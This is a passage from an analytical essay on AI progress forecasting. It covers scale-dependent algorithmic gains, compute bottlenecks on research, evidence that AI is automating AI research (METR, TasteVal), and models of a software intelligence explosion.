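Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they use as the budget of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they can account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012. Switching from LSTMs to transformers that followed Kaplan's rule contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else 2.6. The first two factors make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

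The paper's first version gave a total of 6,930 for the same period. In a summary of that version, MIT FutureTech, the laboratory that led the study, put the share of the two big changes at 91 percent for the larger budgets of 2025. The total clearly depends on details of the method, but the two changes dominate in both versions.

The result's main weakness is how far it extrapolates. The experiments used less than about 10^18 FLOP, but the result describes models with over 10,000 times as much. If the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP unchanged, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. The LSTM's exponent could well be wrong, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but hardly studied how to scale LSTMs. The study also included no experiments on data.

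Other evidence suggests that the share of gains that depend on scale could be even larger. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at only 10^20 FLOP. The two estimates can't both be right, but both studies find that the gain grows with compute.

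Some gains shrink as computing power grows. Patel and Han suspected this might happen with careful selection of training text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the text helped models trained with little compute, but models trained with enough compute did best with no filter.

All these studies measure loss, so it is less clear whether gains in useful abilities also grow with compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes in its main analysis that a new method adds the same amount of capability at every compute budget, and leaves testing that assumption to future work.

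Forethought thinks the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models probably depends on scale, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reward it for solving them. Small models also seem to stop improving at a much lower level. If so, this kind of training, the most important idea since GPT-4, might have failed in 2019 because no model was large enough. Nobody has measured this as cleanly as the switch from LSTMs, though.

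### Progress compared with what?

Algorithmic progress per year is hard to measure when an algorithm's gains depend on scale. Suppose the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 100 relative to the LSTM at the scale of 2018, and by a factor of 1,000 at the scale of 2025. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that a company that only made its 2018 transformer bigger would then appear to have made tenfold algorithmic progress, although its algorithm had not changed.

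Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency rises by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't rise when measured against ordinary transformers, because that advantage stays at a factor of two. A forecaster who extends the first trend may therefore be predicting a stream of new ideas, even though the growth came from one idea, the transformer, introduced in 2017.

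Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved about 20-fold in total for a developer limited to 10^16 FLOP. That is less than the 32-fold improvement over a decade of a chip that doubles in performance every two years. The much larger algorithmic gains went to companies with far more computing power.

### If compute had stopped growing

Forethought uses the first version of the paper to estimate how much algorithms would have improved if training runs had stayed the same size. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the same inventions would have raised efficiency 155-fold, doubling it about every 13 months.

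On a logarithmic scale, half of the progress remains, but almost all of that half comes from the switch to transformers. Without that switch, the other inventions on the list would have brought very little improvement to a laboratory limited to 10^18 FLOP.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a serious weakness in the calculation, which is that it changes the amount of compute but keeps the inventions the same. AI companies may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were building large models. If compute had been stuck at 10^18 FLOP, they would have had good reason to look for methods that suited small training runs, as university laboratories to some extent do now.

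Two simple equations show what is at stake. If A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, the usual assumption is

capability = A × T

so better algorithms always help. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) means the smaller of the two. Suppose T is fixed at 100 units. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 multiplies capability by ten in the first equation and does nothing in the second. Cunningham and colleagues consider the first equation refuted by Gundlach's results. But those results cannot show whether the second reflects a fact about learning algorithms or only about what companies chose to work on.

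Some evidence suggests that progress at a fixed level of performance has continued. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. By early 2026, a program called nanochat could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a rough breakdown of this drop: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering that makes fuller use of the chips, and 8 from better data. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold over seven years, or about 1.9 times a year, the same rate Patel and Han measured in their small experiments.

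The factor of 155 is therefore best treated as a low estimate of what researchers could have achieved with fixed compute, though there is no evidence here that they would have come close to 21,400. The dispute also affects policy. Some proposals to limit the size of training runs would restrict research on algorithms too, because their supporters expect better algorithms to soon make the limit useless. Forethought argues that if most gains depend on scale, a size limit would stay effective for longer than its supporters feared, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

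### Experiments need compute too

Researchers also need compute to find new methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of its models. The rest went to experiments and to training whose results did not go directly into a product. Researchers have found similar proportions at Chinese companies.

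Those experiments may not need to be large, because a method can give its biggest gains at large scale and still show its promise in a small test. However, Josephson (2025) argued in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the most valuable methods needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Josephson's team tested several improvements on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three that worked at small scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5, while the published estimates for the transformer at large scale were 10 to 50.

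Josephson's other example is DeepSeek-V3. US export controls had limited the Chinese company's access to the best chips. The model's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 31 million on more powerful chips. Although better ideas seem to have reduced DeepSeek's need for hardware, Josephson notes that the ideas that helped most work best at large scale, so a laboratory with very small computers could not have benefited in the same way.

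A commenter on the forum version of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* called the central claim false. Researchers developed the three largest advances that Josephson's team had identified (the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention, which saves memory) with runs of about 10^19 FLOP or less, roughly a ten-millionth of a leading training run in 2025. The commenter also pointed out that multi-query attention was the only supposedly scale-dependent method the team had tested, and that they had measured its effect on loss, although its purpose is to make models cheaper to run.

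On this view, the key question is whether careful small experiments can predict large results. They sometimes can, and another commenter gave the example of OpenAI predicting GPT-4's performance from runs that used a thousandth of its compute.

A laboratory without large computers could have found the first of the two big improvements in Gundlach's study, the transformer, but would probably have missed the second, the correction of Kaplan's error. The transformer was already about seven times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^16 FLOP, and a few runs of different sizes would have shown its lead growing. Kaplan's error was almost invisible below 10^20 FLOP, and it came from extrapolating from small models, the method such a laboratory would use.

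Josephson acknowledges the researcher Tom Davidson's objection that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer organisations can now afford experiments at the largest scale. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, far more than anyone had a few years ago. Gundlach's results suggest another reply. If measured progress can continue for years as old ideas gain value with scale, then steady progress doesn't prove that researchers are finding new ideas at a steady rate.

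### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace compute with research labour. They gathered data on staff, wages, chip prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per employee when compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages. Above 1, the two are good substitutes. At zero, a company needs compute and researchers in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers, and extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

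The first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that clever researchers can largely make up for a shortage of chips. The second model assumed that experiments have to grow with the company's largest models, so if the largest model takes 100 times as much compute, the same research budget covers a hundredth as many realistic experiments. This model gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would barely help.

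Neither result is reliable, partly because there were only 27 yearly observations. Taking the size of training runs into account changed the first model's answer, which should not have happened if the model were right. The second model has a worse data problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, following a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments, which is what the model is supposed to study. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, in which final training runs used only a tenth of total compute, although the two sources may define research differently.

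The commenter on Josephson's article who disputed its main claim still agreed that less compute would slow research substantially. They guessed that with the same researchers and a fifth of the compute, algorithmic progress would be about half as fast. That falls between Whitfill and Wu's two answers and is probably as good an estimate as anyone has.

The need for compute could also grow over time. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes the worry that researchers find the easy improvements first and then need more experiments for each new one. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that companies will find it harder to keep expanding their chip supply at the recent pace, which would make it harder to run the experiments that lead to new algorithms.

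Experiments also now compete for chips with coding models. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running these models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months.

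## Whether AI can find the missing ideas itself

OpenAI uses coding models heavily, betting that AI can do part of the research itself. If ideas are the barrier, forecasts depend on whether it can, because companies can hire and train human researchers only slowly but can run as many AI researchers as their chips allow.

### Patel's argument

For much of 2025 and 2026, Patel argued that AGI was not imminent because models could not learn on the job. In November 2026 Patel still thought they lacked this ability, but now expected AI to do most of the work of supplying it. The argument has five steps:

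1. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answers. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.
2. AI research also has measures that a computer can check. The most obvious is loss on text that a model has not seen.
3. Many past advances joined ideas that already existed. Before 2017, several researchers had seen that attention, the mechanism by which a transformer compares tokens, could spread training over many processors and carry information across long texts. Current models are good at this kind of work because they know many fields and don't give up.
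4. Advances made for one purpose often turn out to be general. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, and it also proved good at generating images. They first got reasoning models working on school mathematics and simple programming.
5. An AI system that is good only at machine-learning research could therefore produce successors that are good at nearly everything.

Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. After that, a single year might bring as much progress as the period from GPT-3 to GPT-6, and superintelligence might arrive by 2030.

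The argument requires only that AI have the narrow skill needed to find the missing ideas, not that today's models be general. It is consistent with GPT-6's inability to edit Patel's videos.

The third step benefits from hindsight. A researcher in 2015 had hundreds of published ideas to combine, and few people knew which combination to try. AI can try far more combinations, but each trial takes compute, and small trials can be misleading, as they were for Kaplan's rule for dividing a training budget.

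### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Even if Claude finished its 26 percent instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast if people did the rest at their old pace. The actual speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

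OpenAI's figures have similar limits. Among its researchers, the heaviest tenth of AI users increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August, but this measures usage, not results. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that its agents completed without help rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). The same article reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks deep learning research could speed up like an avalanche around 2027.

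The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

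That figure comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

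*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. If METR's guess is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, which fits the suspicion that Anthropic's first speed-up came from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning.

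Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives an example of what the public missed. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". From figures in the private version, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 on one indicator. Anthropic thought its own central estimate, just under 2, was more likely too high than too low.

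METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help, less than a year away. But AI could double the pace on well-specified tasks by doing a great deal of engineering and tuning, without having any important new ideas.

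### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI chooses experiments, separately from how well it programs. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. The Researcher then decides what to try next. It has 40 hours of computation on a single H100 chip.

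The researchers keep the eight tasks secret, but they published a ninth, which they did not use, that shows the kind of work involved. In it, the Researcher has about 5 billion tokens of messy web text in nine languages and must pick 500 million to train a small model on, so that the model predicts good-quality text in all nine languages as well as possible.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who worked under the same conditions and without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. If that attempt took 40 hours of computation to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

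Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95 percent range of 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, a result that took the best expert 40 hours of computation would take the model about 17. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

Performance measured by the quality of the result at the end of the 40 hours improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Models are rapidly getting better at matching good experts, but are improving more slowly at surpassing them. The ability to surpass experts probably matters more for finding a missing method.

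Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had a model label 540 of the AI submissions by comparing them with published research:

- "Tuned" submissions followed an existing recipe.
- "Composed" ones combined published components in a new way.
- "Modified" ones changed the structure of at least one component.
- "Invented" ones contained a component that did not exist in the literature.

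None of the 540, and none of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs, counted as invented. Modified submissions were rare before GPT-5.6 Sol.

The experts did not invent anything either, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that AI cannot find new ideas. Of the experts' submissions, 20 percent were tuned, 72 percent composed and 8 percent modified. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, or the tasks may not reward it. The result also weakens Patel's argument less than it first appears to, since the experts mostly combined known ideas, which is what Patel says has driven progress.

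TasteVal gives models a clear score to improve, which real research often lacks. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and gave models only a general description of the goal. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The comparison is also unfair to the model because the experts had still seen their scores. Even with a clear score, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance, whereas the best human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored smaller improvements.

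The Researcher never chooses which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing that choice, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers about which proposal was better 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the estimate for another human researcher was 77 percent. However, this measures agreement with human opinion, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked.

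### Solving problems and choosing them

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that mathematics is more than proof. In an essay that Patel quotes, Ord says there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or found new fields. If finding the missing method is more like founding a field than solving a problem, AI's recent successes in mathematics are weak evidence that it will find the method.

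Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that machine learning needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, so for them inventing group theory matters more than settling a long list of conjectures, whereas AI companies mostly want methods that work. Deep learning has advanced for fifteen years without much new theory, and a system that worked through thousands of unglamorous ideas would be very valuable to these companies.

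A new training method is also easier to check than a new concept, because researchers can find out within weeks whether it works. It can take a century to find out whether a conceptual breakthrough was a good one, a point made in Patel's conversation with Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos.

This reply seems right about most of the improvements recorded so far. It is weaker against someone like Deutsch, who thinks the missing idea is philosophical. Patel proposes a relevant test, which is to train a model only on text written before 1700 and see how quickly it can work out general relativity. Deutsch would find success hard to dismiss, since curved spacetime is his example of an idea that no amount of data contains.

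Cindy Wu, writing on X, objected to a different step. To improve a measure, somebody first has to define it so that a system cannot raise its score without getting better at what matters. Wu thinks turning vague goals into such measures is most of the work of building AGI, and that Patel's argument leaves out this work.

Patel replied that good measures already exist and don't depend on any particular method. Besides loss, one could count how many open mathematical problems a system solves or time how long it takes to master an unfamiliar video game. A real advance should show up on many of these measures at once. As for data, Patel's experiments with Han suggest that much of the improvement has come from better filtering and synthetic text, and machine-learning researchers can work on both without being experts in other subjects.

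Recent history gives Wu some support. A system that judged ideas only by pretraining loss would have missed the value of reinforcement learning, the most important idea between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Unfamiliar video games were a good measure until September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 but still could not do an editor's job. Each proxy seems to work for a while and then needs replacing, and so far people have designed the replacements.

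But AI may be learning to design measures. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, the models built their own tests in almost every run. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly took its tests from its training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly. The newer Opus 5.0 more often searched for public data similar to what it predicted the hidden test contained.

Researchers at smaller companies have a more practical doubt. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that the parts of research where models have poor judgement, or can't check their own work, hold back the rest. People do not become a hundred times as productive by using a model that writes vastly more code than they do. Schulman says that each new model amazes its users, then starts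 to seem dumb after a month or so, and that it is hard to predict how many times this cycle will repeat.

In the same discussion, Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at Baseten, asked how far the present recipe of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If it is very far, many AI systems doing research, mostly by tuning and recombining that recipe, could make steady progress without getting near the best learner.

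### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Patel brought together two forecasters who agree on much of this evidence but predict different dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. After that, he expects progress to accelerate greatly and weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly". He sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert will happen before 2029.

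Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts it at about 20 percent, and his median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that better software alone, with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data, can keep improving itself through many factors of ten before stalling. He does accept that AI is useful in research, and he expects that by the end of 2027 it will beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

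The two forecasts differ less than the dates 2027 and 2040 suggest. Erdil gives a fast route a one-in-five chance, and his median is late because he expects a long wait if that route fails. Kokotajlo's dates also depend heavily on a few inputs. With his settings from August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model gave a median date for superintelligence of mid-2030. When Jaffe and Sherburn replaced his assumption about how fast AI's research judgement improves with the recent trend from TasteVal, the median moved to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend continues and that AI gets better at choosing problems as quickly as it does at designing experiments.

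### The ratio r

Many models of an intelligence explosion express Erdil's doubt as a single number. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the usual way to estimate it:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

Research inputs are the labour and computing power used to find better methods. If efficiency doubles once in the time inputs take to double, r is 1. If it doubles twice, r is 2.

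Once AI does the research, better algorithms also increase the amount of research that can be done. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each doubling takes more work than the last. The parameter r compares the growth in research capacity with the growth in difficulty. When r is above 1, capacity grows faster, and each doubling comes sooner than the one before. When r is below 1, progress slows unless somebody adds more hardware, and at exactly 1 the pace stays constant.

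Small errors in r matter because of the threshold, and gains that depend on scale are a likely source of error. Forethought estimates that efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7 if training runs had not grown. Hardware would be roughly fixed in an explosion driven by software alone, so the slower rate may be the relevant one. Using the slower rate, with research inputs unchanged, multiplies r by 7/13, which cuts it by 46 percent.

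Suppose research inputs doubled every 10 months, a round number chosen for illustration. At the faster rate, inputs grew 1.62-fold during each doubling of efficiency. Since the next doubling took no longer, it must have needed 1.62 times as much research. If AI takes over and each doubling of efficiency doubles the research force, the next one takes only 1.62/2, or 81 percent, as long. The slower rate gives the opposite result:

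| | Efficiency doubles every 7 months | Efficiency doubles every 13 months |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.43 | 0.77 |
| Extra work needed for each new doubling | 1.62-fold | 2.46-fold |
| Next doubling, once AI does the research | 5.7 months | 16 months |
| The one after that | 4.6 months | 20 months |

The same correction would not matter if r were 3 to begin with, since it would still be 1.6 afterwards.

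Davidson accepts that scale-dependent gains inflate r but thinks the correction is usually small. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold efficiency gain. To remove the effect of scale, it could use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 methods might need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, a 2.5-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, this correction reduces the efficiency growth by about a quarter.

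If the company makes the comparison every few months, compute has less time to grow between measurements, and the correction shrinks further. Davidson guesses that companies do make it that often. Forethought's correction was so large because the transformer became more valuable over eight years of growing compute.

Davidson invented his numbers for the example, and he asks companies to publish the real ones. Until they do, his reply holds only for estimates of r that use companies' own frequent measurements, not for estimates that forecasters make by comparing public models many years apart.

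An r above 1 is also not enough if people remain part of the process. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that progress would sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch index raised research effort by about 17 percent, whereas reported gains suggested about 9 percent. Their calculation left out better choice of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn found that this could close the gap for most plausible settings, provided that AI directs all the experiments and no research money goes to people. If a third of that money still goes to people, progress sustains itself only under the more favourable half of the settings, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending.

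### What each reading implies for dates

If the main barrier is a missing method, general intelligence arrives when a person or an AI finds that method, so trends in compute do little to predict the date. If the method combines published ideas, as the transformer largely did, AI might find it within a few years, and Kokotajlo's dates are reasonable. The value of r hardly matters here, because one discovery would be enough and the machines to run it already exist. If the method needs an idea nobody has had, TasteVal is no evidence that AI can supply it, and forecasters should spread their probability over decades.

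Rapid progress is less informative under the ceiling reading, because automated research could double the pace of improvement in current methods and only reach their ceiling sooner. A high r measured on those methods would not predict progress after they level off. Someone who holds this reading should expect impressive scores for another year or two and then a wait of unknown length. That fits a late median such as Erdil's, although his reasons are different. The wait could be short if the automated researchers can also work on alternatives to the stalled methods.

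On the margin reading, forecasters can estimate the wait for general intelligence with ordinary arithmetic. If it needs a thousand times today's effective compute, training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and software improves threefold a year, then effective compute grows 12.3-fold a year and reaches the goal in 33 months. If AI doubles the pace of software progress, to ninefold a year, the wait falls to 23 months. The wait falls by less than half because part of the growth still comes from chips. The saving might not be much more than those ten months if r is below 1, but if r is above 1, each software doubling would come faster than the last and the date would move closer still.
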